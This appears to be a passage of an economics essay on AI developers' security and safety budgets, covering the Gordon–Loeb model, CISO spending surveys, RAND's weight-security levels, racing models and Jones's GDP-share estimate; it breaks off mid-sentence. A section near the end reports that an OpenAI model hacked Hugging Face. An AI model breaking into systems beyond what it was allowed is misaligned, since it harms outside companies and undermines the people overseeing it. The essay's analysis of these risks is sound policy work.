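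In this model, the defender's best choice may be to pay for full deterrence, to spend less, or to spend nothing, and a slight change in circumstances can move it from one to another. If the weights were worth $10 billion to the thief, deterrence would cost $9.9 billion, about as much as the company would expect to lose with no new protection. Above that value, the company's cheapest option is to add no protection and accept that it will probably lose the weights. A government that wanted the weights for strategic reasons could well value them that highly.

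## What organisations spend on cybersecurity, and what the figures say about AI developers

Few companies can estimate the inputs to the Gordon–Loeb model well, so a chief information security officer (CISO) often defends a budget by comparing it with what similar companies spend. These comparisons commonly measure security spending as a share of either IT spending or revenue. For an AI developer, a budget based on the IT share can be 16 times as large as one based on the revenue share.

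### What the surveys found

The *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) draws on a survey of 587 CISOs by IANS, a security research firm, and Artico Search, an executive recruiter. On average, security accounted for 10.9 percent of IT spending and 0.69 percent of revenue. The survey ran from April to August 2025. Of the CISOs, 88 percent were in the United States, and financial and technology companies made up 42 percent of the sample. The CISOs reported their own figures, and the averages are means, so a few very high shares can pull them up.

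Staff took 39 percent of the average security budget, software 29 percent and outsourcing 12 percent. The rest went to hardware, training, projects and discretionary spending. The survey had no separate category for guards or secure buildings, which matter more to a company protecting a frontier model than to most companies in the sample.

Security's share of IT spending rose from 8.6 percent in 2020 to 11.9 percent in 2024, then fell to 10.9 percent in 2025. Security budgets still grew by an average of 4 percent that year, but the share fell because IT spending grew faster. IANS and Artico Search attribute that faster growth partly to AI and cloud computing. If the same companies had answered in both years, their IT spending would have had to grow by about 14 percent to produce that drop.

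The 2026 edition covered more than 500 security executives. *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026) reports that average budget growth was 5 percent, but the median was zero. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that budgets ranged from about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at those with over $10 billion. One million dollars is 1 percent of $100 million, while $30 million is 0.3 percent of $10 billion, so large companies probably spend a smaller share of their revenue on security.

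The share of security leaders who report growing budgets depends heavily on who is surveyed. In the IANS survey, 64 percent of CISOs expected a larger budget in 2027. The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders worldwide and found that over 80 percent were continuing to increase their budgets into 2027.

The best recent figures for retail and hospitality come from RH-ISAC, a group whose member companies in those industries share information about threats. Its *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* says the 2026 benchmark drew on more than 200 CISOs. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that security spending was 0.75 percent of revenue, up from 0.57 percent a year earlier, and 5.8 percent of the IT budget. It puts IT spending at 3.9 percent of revenue.

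Those three averages can't all describe one typical company. A company that spent 3.9 percent of its revenue on IT, and 5.8 percent of that on security, would spend 0.23 percent of its revenue on security, not 0.75 percent. Different CISOs may have answered each question, or a few companies with unusually high security spending may have raised the average share of revenue. Two companies in the same industry could end up with very different security budgets if one aimed for 5.8 percent of IT spending and the other for 0.75 percent of revenue.

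Surveys of financial firms are older. Deloitte's *Pursuing cybersecurity maturity* reports a 2019 survey conducted with FS-ISAC, the financial industry's counterpart to RH-ISAC. The firms spent between 6 and 14 percent of their IT budgets on security, averaging 10 percent, and between 0.2 and 0.9 percent of revenue, averaging about 0.3 percent. Small firms spent a larger share of their IT budget on security than large ones (12 percent against 9) but a smaller share of revenue (0.2 percent against 0.4).

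FS-ISAC (2020) ran the next survey from late 2019 to January 2020. Respondents spent an average of 10.9 percent of their IT budget on cybersecurity, or about $2,700 per employee, according to the *Journal of Cyber Policy*'s *Deloitte and FS-ISAC survey reveals why firms may need to prioritize*. By 2023, Deloitte reported that security budgets had shrunk relative to revenue in banking and insurance and grown slightly in investment management.

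| Survey | Who answered | Share of IT spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search, 2025 | 587 CISOs, many industries | 10.9% | 0.69% |
| RH-ISAC, 2026 | 200+ CISOs, retail and hospitality | 5.8% | 0.75% |
| Deloitte and FS-ISAC, 2019 | Financial firms | 10% (range 6–14%) | 0.3% (range 0.2–0.9%) |
| The same survey | Clearing houses, exchanges and payment processors | About 15% | 0.75% |

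The last row is the closest comparison here with a heavily regulated industry whose failure would hurt many outsiders. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, so a successful attack on one could disrupt a whole market. These firms spent about 2.5 times the share of their IT budgets on security that retailers and hotels did in the later survey, but the same share of revenue, so they look unusually careful only when security spending is measured against IT budgets.

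### Why an average is not an optimum

The surveys suggest that security budgets often depend on things other than the losses they would prevent. According to the 2026 IANS report, quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, an organization's ownership and financial performance matter most for budget growth. Hinton reports that budgets grew by an average of 14 percent at venture-backed companies and 1 percent at government bodies. Among CISOs whose budgets shrank, 78 percent cited companywide cost-cutting, which is not evidence that the danger had fallen.

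Companies also base their security budgets partly on what other companies spend. IANS and Artico Search advise CISOs to research budgets in their sector and peer group before asking for money, which is sensible for someone who has to persuade a finance department. But if a whole industry spends too little, a company that matches the average will too, and its figure will make the average look more reliable to the next company that checks.

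Regulation also complicates the comparison. A regulated company may have to buy protection that its own expected loss would not justify, so its budget partly reflects the rules it faces. Accounting also affects the figures. In an earlier Deloitte survey, the largest financial firms spent from 5 to 20 percent of their IT budgets on security. Deloitte suggested that those near 20 percent might be counting the full cost of equipment when they bought it instead of spreading it over several years, or might still be building their defenses.

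Attacks can also push spending up. American Banker reported in 2019 that some of the largest banks had tripled their security budgets in three or four years amid a surge of attacks. But breaches at other companies seldom seem to be the main reason for an increase. In the 2026 IANS survey, only 3 percent of CISOs with growing budgets cited a major breach in their industry, while 48 percent cited increased business or operational risk (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*). These answers don't show how companies respond to their own breaches.

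There seems to be no good evidence that companies that spend a larger share on security suffer fewer or cheaper breaches. The nearest finding is from the 2019 survey of financial firms, where those that spent more did not necessarily rate higher on maturity, which measures how well developed a company's defenses are. Deloitte concluded that how a firm spends is at least as important as how much it spends.

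That finding is weak evidence against spending more. Companies that face more attacks have good reason to spend more, so a simple comparison could make effective protection look useless. A better study would compare companies that face similar attacks but spend different amounts for an unrelated reason. Companywide cost-cutting might provide such cases, if researchers could also get reliable data on breaches.

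Lawrence Gordon wrote in Claims Journal that there is "no definitive answer" to how much an organization should invest, and he offered no standard percentage. A company can still use benchmarks to see whether its budget is unusual and, if it is, find out why.

### Applying the ratios to an AI developer

The hypothetical company in the first section spends $40 billion a year, $30 billion of it on compute. Suppose it also has $30 billion in revenue and 5,000 employees, and $1 billion of its other spending goes to ordinary IT such as laptops, office software and payroll systems. The table applies the survey averages to this company.

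| Benchmark | Applied to | Security budget |
|---|---|---|
| $2,700 per employee (financial firms) | 5,000 employees | $13.5m |
| 10.9% of IT spending (many industries) | $1bn of ordinary IT | $109m |
| 0.69% of revenue (many industries) | $30bn | $207m |
| 0.75% of revenue (retail and hospitality) | $30bn | $225m |
| 5.8% of IT spending (retail and hospitality) | $31bn, including compute | $1.8bn |
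| 10.9% of IT spending (many industries) | $31bn, including compute | $3.4bn |
| 15% of IT spending (exchanges and similar firms) | $31bn, including compute | $4.7bn |

Applying the two main IANS averages gives $207 million and $3.4 billion. The results differ so much because this company spends slightly more on compute and other IT than it earns in revenue, whereas the averages imply that an ordinary company spends only about 6 percent of its revenue on IT.

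The company in the first section spent $400 million on security. That is 1.3 percent of its revenue, almost twice the average, and also 1.3 percent of its IT spending, about an eighth of the average. It could accurately be called a heavy spender on security by the first measure or a light one by the second.

Neither denominator suits an AI developer well. The need for protection doesn't grow in proportion to the compute bill, as a share of IT spending would imply. A second data centre running the same model gives a thief another place to try but doesn't double what they could take. The rent that developers pay for compute also covers some protection, such as the cloud provider's guards and locked buildings.

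A share of revenue has the opposite problem. It would allow almost nothing to protect a powerful model that a company has trained but not yet sold access to, because the model has brought in little revenue. Spending per employee is the least suitable benchmark, since a few thousand people can build a model that costs billions of dollars. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC had roughly 250,000 employees each. At $3,000 per employee, the top of the range in the 2019 survey, American Banker estimated that each bank spent about $750 million a year on security.

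The ratios would also diverge over time. If a developer's compute spending grew fourfold a year, as You estimates for Anthropic, a security budget set at a fixed share of IT spending would quadruple every year. The average company in the IANS survey raised its security budget by 5 percent. A security team could hardly increase its spending fourfold each year without wasting some of the money, because it would have to hire and train people at the same pace.

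### What protection against capable attackers would cost

A company can also set a budget by deciding which attackers it must stop and then working out the cost. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, provides a framework for this based on a literature review and interviews with 32 experts. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop, and lists measures for each. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

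| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
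| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

Because model weights are so large, limiting how fast data can leave makes them slower to steal. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 12 days to copy one terabyte, which gives the company time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. A few thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

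In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible because some of the technology still needed development. It expected the full set of measures to require help from national security agencies. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed that most AI laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. He said Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen. This growth shows how quickly a developer can improve from a low base, but hiring cannot supply the equipment that SL5 also requires.

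In a later essay for the think tank IFP, some of the RAND report's authors proposed a national effort to reach SL5. They wrote that no existing facility could make full use of frontier models while defending them against the most capable states. They also criticized the developers' commitments at the time. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism.

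Public cost estimates for SL5 are very rough. Ladish guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said this estimate was not well calibrated. For the hypothetical company, a third would be $13.3 billion a year. That is 33 times what the company spends on security now and nearly four times the largest sum based on the IANS ratios. Where the Gordon–Loeb model's 37 percent ceiling applies, the company should spend that much only if it would otherwise expect to lose at least $36 billion a year, which is more than its revenue.

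IFP's essay estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them. A $30 billion program spread over ten years would cost $3 billion a year before staff and maintenance, and several developers could share the facilities. SL5 would then cost each company far less than a third of its budget. But the essay doesn't separate the extra cost of security from the ordinary cost of a large data center, so the two estimates can't be compared directly.

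Much of the cost would not appear in a security budget. According to RAND, SL4 requires larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. If such rules made the hypothetical company's $18 billion of research compute 5 percent less productive, the loss would be worth $900 million a year, more than twice its security budget. Better software that let researchers run experiments on the weights without being able to copy them could reduce that loss.

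Ladish cited RAND's interim report for the view that the necessary research and development could take as long as five years. IFP's plan would begin with small pilot facilities that could run finished models but not train new ones. A developer that expects to need SL5 in 2031 may therefore have to start paying in 2026, when its models are less dangerous. That spending would look excessive if judged only against the expected loss in 2026.

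RAND has since extended its work from weights to the methods used to build models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues warn that some protective measures might need government support and years of preparation. They leave each organization to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. These insights can be very valuable. RAND reports that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that stole the methods could train a similar model at lower cost without stealing the weights.

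Methods are also harder to protect, since many employees need to know them and can carry them in their heads. Ladish puts the cost of the American F-35 fighter program's intellectual property at more than $50 billion, yet Chinese hackers stole many of the designs by first breaking into less secure companies that worked on the aircraft. An AI developer also depends on outside firms for chips, software and data centers, so those firms have to pay for part of the protection it needs.

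## Why a developer's own optimum falls short of society's

If thieves use stolen model weights to attack hospitals or banks, most of the damage falls on people who had no say in the developer's security budget. The original Gordon–Loeb model counts only the firm's own losses. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended it to include outsiders' losses. If *L*<sub>P</sub> is the firm's loss and *L*<sub>E</sub> is the outsiders' loss, the firm still picks the security spending *z* at which −*S*<sub>z</sub>*L*<sub>P</sub> = 1, but the social optimum is the *z* at which −*S*<sub>z</sub>(*L*<sub>P</sub> + *L*<sub>E</sub>) = 1. Where the 37 percent ceiling on spending holds, including outsiders raises it by 37 percent of their expected loss.

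### Losses that fall on outsiders

In the theft example, suppose the thieves would do $90 billion of damage to other people on top of the developer's $10 billion loss. The best amount to spend given the full $100 billion loss is (√200 − 1) × $100 million, or about $1.31 billion, compared with $347 million if only the developer's loss counts. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the best spending by only 3.8, because each halving of the risk costs twice as much as the one before.

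The extra $967 million would lower the probability of theft from about 4.5 percent to 1.4 percent and reduce expected losses by about $3.1 billion. The company would receive only a tenth of that benefit, so it would be spending $967 million to gain $306 million.

The table repeats the calculation for different prices of protection.

| Cost of halving the risk once | Company's best amount | Society's best amount | Chance of theft, company's choice | Chance of theft, society's choice |
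|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25m | $199m | $682m | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| $100m | $347m | $1.31bn | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| $500m | $500m | $2.66bn | 10.0% | 3.2% |
| $1bn | $414m | $3.47bn | 14.1% | 4.5% |
| $2bn | $0 | $4.32bn | 20.0% | 6.3% |

The gap in spending is widest where protection is expensive. If the first halving costs $2 billion, the company should buy no new protection, while society would want it to spend more than $4 billion. The isolated networks and special hardware in RAND's highest security level probably belong at the expensive end of the table. If every halving cost $100 million, as in Gordon and Loeb's second family, the gap would be much smaller. The company should then spend $379 million, and society would want it to spend $711 million.

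Even careful managers can choose the lower amount. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers (2018) warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* that externalities may lead companies to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity.

### Losses larger than the company

If courts always made the developer pay in full for outsiders' losses, its best amount of safety spending would match society's. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it causes, and an article in Lawfare lists this as one of three causes of underinvestment in AI safety, along with racing and slow regulation.

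Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, estimates the size of the problem with an example adapted from the writer Dean Ball. A company is worth $800 billion, and one of its models could contribute to an event that causes $5 trillion in damage. Part of the company's value is goodwill, which it would lose in such a crisis, so Baker assumes that claims of $400 billion would be enough to bankrupt it. If the event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society but only $40 million to the company, because claims above $400 billion would not add to the company's loss.

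Baker calculates that, with diminishing returns, the company would spend $13.3 million on prevention, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. Those amounts fit a curve on which each additional $20 million cuts the remaining risk by 90%. On that curve, society's expected loss would be about $109 million at the company's chosen spending (Baker puts it at $122 million) and $8.7 million at the spending society would want. The company would therefore spend more than a third of what society would want but leave it with over 12 times as much risk.

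Limited liability also affects which kinds of safety work a company buys. Suppose an emergency shutdown system could cut a disaster's damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion without making the disaster less likely. The system would be worth $400 million to society but nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt either way. Such a developer has some reason to prevent disasters but no reason to make them smaller, unless it can bring the damage below the level that would bankrupt it.

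One proposed remedy would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company could not. Each would owe a share based on its risk, perhaps estimated from its compute and AI revenue (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). In Baker's example, five companies that could each pay $400 billion would cover $2 trillion of the $5 trillion. They would have a strong reason to watch one another. But a formula based on compute and revenue would mostly reward a company for being small, and the company that caused the disaster would lose no more than it would without the remedy.

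### Racing to be first

Competition can widen the gap if slowing down for safety lets a rival win. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years. Developers have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on that money.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of zero. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* measures enmity, or how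 much the team minds losing.

The teams reach a Nash equilibrium when none can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2 and face an 80 percent chance.

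If every team's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level to its lead divided by *e*, again up to 1. Any more safety would tempt the runner-up to cut its own and overtake. With two teams the average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is 67 percent, and with five teams it rises to 83 percent. More information therefore makes the race more dangerous, which *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising.

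Later models include time and money. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each of *N* developers chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research. Gan holds safety research at 5 percent, and customers get the rest. The developers are all moving through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all of them. Each developer's payoff is

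(probability of no catastrophe) × *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup> × (*B* + *p*Π).

*T* is the month in which the developer finishes, and *r* is the monthly discount rate. *B* is what the developer is worth if it survives but doesn't become the commercial leader, Π is the extra prize for becoming the leader, and *p* is its chance of doing so. A one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

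Suppose one of three equal developers considers finishing a month earlier. In Gan's baseline, impatience makes that month worth 0.25 percent of its payoff, and better odds of the prize add 2.5 percent. Against this gain of 2.75 percent, the developer weighs the added danger. Its own research accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, and it ignores the losses that a catastrophe would cause its rivals. It therefore keeps speeding up until a one-month delay by all three would lower the total hazard by 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. In symbols, the equilibrium is where

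*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*V* is the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. If a rule set the same research share for all three developers, one of them would win the prize however fast they moved. They would then all slow down until *V* equaled *r*, or 0.25 percentage points.

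| Case in Gan's baseline | Compute for capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

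These figures illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. The 18 months and 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo leads, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would put half of their compute into capability research. The common rule is not society's optimum, because it includes only the developers' own payoffs and leaves out what customers would gain from faster progress and what outsiders would lose in a catastrophe.

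The prize's share of the added risk depends on which problem Gan corrects first. Removing the prize's link to speed first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count the full hazard of its own research, the prize accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The two problems multiply each other, so neither percentage alone measures the effect of competition.

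Forcing developers to do more safety research would help less than it seems. If Gan requires a 25 percent safety share, the three developers raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. This leaves no compute for customers, which is possible only because the developers' payoff excludes customer revenue. A real developer needs that revenue, so it would probably offset less of the added safety.

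*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides fixed resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they would expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

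An example shows why that can be rational. Suppose AGI would be worth $1 trillion to the winner if it went well, a disaster would cost every firm $1 trillion, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Even the winner then has an expected loss of $200 billion. But a firm that stays out while two others race has an expected loss of $600 billion. If it joins and has a one-third chance of winning, its expected loss falls to about $467 billion. Joining would still be its better choice even if its entry raised the chance of disaster to 69 percent. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the paper's three authors teach, this helps explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

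The models differ on how rivals respond when one developer slows down unilaterally. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can credibly commit to more safety leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, a small slowdown leads rivals to slow down only if the prize is large enough, which with three developers means more than three times *B*. Gan's baseline is exactly at that threshold, so a small slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others, while a large one makes them slow down part of the way.

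Competing firms can also hold back without a government rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it is possible only while the leading firm is above the threshold.

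Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 4 percent a year, and safety advances at half the top speed. Two tied firms that stay level with the threshold give up 2 percentage points of growth, which leaves them better off if racing would bring a hazard of more than about 2 percent a year. Even then, either firm might gain by pulling ahead alone, in which case restraint would not last. At a low hazard, both firms race. At an intermediate hazard, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At a high hazard, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

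In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about rivals makes restraint easier, the opposite of the result in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. A firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose a safety level once, so learning that the race is close only pushes them to cut it, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves. Frontier developers release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation, at least until one developer gets so far ahead that rivals can no longer respond.

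### Safety research that helps rivals

One developer's safety research also benefits its rivals, much as a breach harms outsiders. Suppose a project costs $500 million and would prevent $400 million in expected losses at each of three developers. Together they would avoid $1.2 billion in expected losses, but none would pay for the project alone. Each also has a reason to wait for another to pay.

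Keeping the results secret would not solve this problem, because a catastrophe at a rival could hurt the developer too. Once a developer has a good safety method, it may therefore want others to use it. But wanting to share a method gives the developer little reason to pay for the research behind it, and sharing may help a rival release its next model sooner.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms can also release models too early or too late, compared with firms that maximize their joint profit. Some release early to gain an advantage, while others wait so that they can learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves. Releasing too early becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

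Sharing capability research can remove the reason to race. Gan calculates that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Each would also take the full hazard into account, because its work would speed up everyone's progress. But published findings would reach foreign competitors too, and any delay in publishing would give the discoverer a head start.

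### Customers who pay for safer models

Competition can also encourage safety where a developer's customers suffer the consequences of poor models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which one developer sells access to its model to several competing businesses. A travel agency, for example, might use a chatbot that gives travelers bad legal advice about cancellations. The agency would face fines or damage to its reputation, so it is willing to pay for a safer model.

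The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each business over the access fee. Each business can add its own safety training before competing for customers. The expected cost of accidents falls with the amount of training data in the same way as the risk in Gordon and Loeb's first family.

A business with a safer model has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Tsoy finds that competing businesses therefore invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize the industry's profit. As more businesses enter, however, total safety investment can fall at first and then rise. Each new business reduces the others' sales and therefore how much each invests, but the developer's investment helps all of its customers at once and so grows with their number.

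The developer may still invest too little in safety, because it recovers only part of what that work is worth to its business customers. If it charges a flat subscription and has half of the bargaining power, it takes half of that value into account when deciding how much to invest, and even less if it charges by usage. The customers would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they can't because each negotiates its fee separately.

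Tsoy also works out what regulation would do in this market.

| Policy | Effect on safety investment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the finished product | Rises if the minimum is above what businesses already choose | Businesses may stop using AI |
| Audits that hold the developer to a minimum | The developer invests more, businesses may invest less, and the total does not fall | The developer may leave the market |
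| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits and perhaps slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety work | Rises if the money goes to the right firms | Needs public money |

Subsidies should go to businesses where they do some of their own safety training, and to the developer where it does all of it. How much investment responds depends on how quickly the returns to safety data diminish. If doubling the data halves the remaining cost of accidents, a regulator would have to quadruple the cost of each accident to double investment. A subsidy covering three quarters of the businesses' training costs would have the same effect.

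In the model, outside support can also replace private spending. When the developer makes its AI model safer, each business cuts its own effective safety investment by the same amount, until that investment reaches zero. Grants for work that companies would have done anyway could have a similar effect, because the companies could spend the savings on something else.

Tsoy's results are more favorable to regulation than Gan's because Tsoy models a single developer, with no reward for being first. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks. The model applies best to harms that customers notice and can trace to a product, such as toxic answers or bad advice. A travel agency would hardly pay more to lower the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, because nearly all of the benefit would go to other people.

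### Larger leads and visible incidents

A developer with a large lead may choose to spend more on safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that cares about catastrophic risk but has to keep ahead of less careful rivals. If extra capability has diminishing returns, a stronger developer loses less by moving resources to safety, so it can justify moving more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level likewise rises in proportion to its lead when information is public. The finding in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also fits this pattern.

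This argument can justify capability research as a way to make more safety work possible later, but the effect may be small. Redwood Research notes that advances spread to rivals through products, hiring, conversations and hacking, which shortens the developer's lead. Capability research also brings dangerous models closer. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources lowers the risk of doom only when there are few enough firms that AGI still has a positive expected payoff. With more firms than that, extra resources raise the risk.

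The argument also depends on why the developer spends money on safety. Redwood Research argues that a developer that mainly wants to satisfy regulators, employees or the public will choose the measures that please them most for the least cost. Those measures may do little about the largest risks, so a bigger safety budget could buy much less protection than the same money would at a developer that was itself concerned about those risks.

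A visible failure can also strengthen the commercial case for safety. Some AI safety advocates argue that this happened in 2026, after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claim is plausible, because businesses don't want to buy an AI agent that might break into other companies' systems, and incidents like this make new liability laws more likely. But developers have not published safety budgets from before and after the incident, so outsiders can't measure any increase. The IANS survey is a reason for caution, since it suggests that breaches at other companies seldom raise security budgets.

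## How much of national income a society should spend on AI risk

If developers spend less on safety than society would want, a government trying to close the gap needs an estimate of the right amount. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates it by applying the marginal rule to a whole country. In his model, existential risk is the chance that AI kills everyone, and spending is measured as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most scenarios, even for people who care only about their own survival. That conclusion depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk, and the model seems to understate what the spending costs.

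### The price of a small risk of death

Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Researchers estimate it by asking people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or by looking at how much more employers pay for dangerous work, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying for $1,000 more a year. Ten thousand of them would receive an extra $10 million in total, and one of them would be expected to die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not a sum for which anyone would agree to die.

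Jones values a statistical life at $10 million. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger were two decades away, people could spread that payment out at $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and no one knows whether money can do that. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, acknowledges that the simple calculation ignores how effective the spending would be.

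During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could make sense. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount. An earlier paper by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and found that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

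In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari questions the comparison with Covid. People could count the deaths from Covid, and the cost of fighting it was fairly clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it's less obvious what a government would be buying.

### The condition for the best share

In Jones's model, a typical person has income *y* and divides it between consumption, *c*, and reducing the risk, *x*. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. The person chooses *x* to maximize

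*u*(*c*) + [1 − δ(*x*)]β*V*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consumption now, δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction after spending *x*, and *V* is the value of the life that remains if the person survives. β discounts that value because it lies in the future. At the best *x*, the last dollar is worth the same in either use:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*.

Let *s* be the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, so that *x*/*c* equals *s*/(1 − *s*). Multiplying both sides of the condition by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*)*c* gives

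*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × β*V*/[*u*′(*c*)*c*].

The first term on the right, η, is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the risk itself. The third is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their annual consumption. It is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000.

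Jones then tries deliberately low numbers. If 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by only 0.01 percent of its level, η is 0.01. With a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent, and *s* is almost the same. Jones called this amount "likely optimal" in a January 2025 draft but changed that to "could be optimal" in March. The weaker wording fits better, because 0.01 is a guess about effectiveness rather than a measured minimum.

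### The range of results

For fuller results, Jones needs to say how risk responds to money, and assumes

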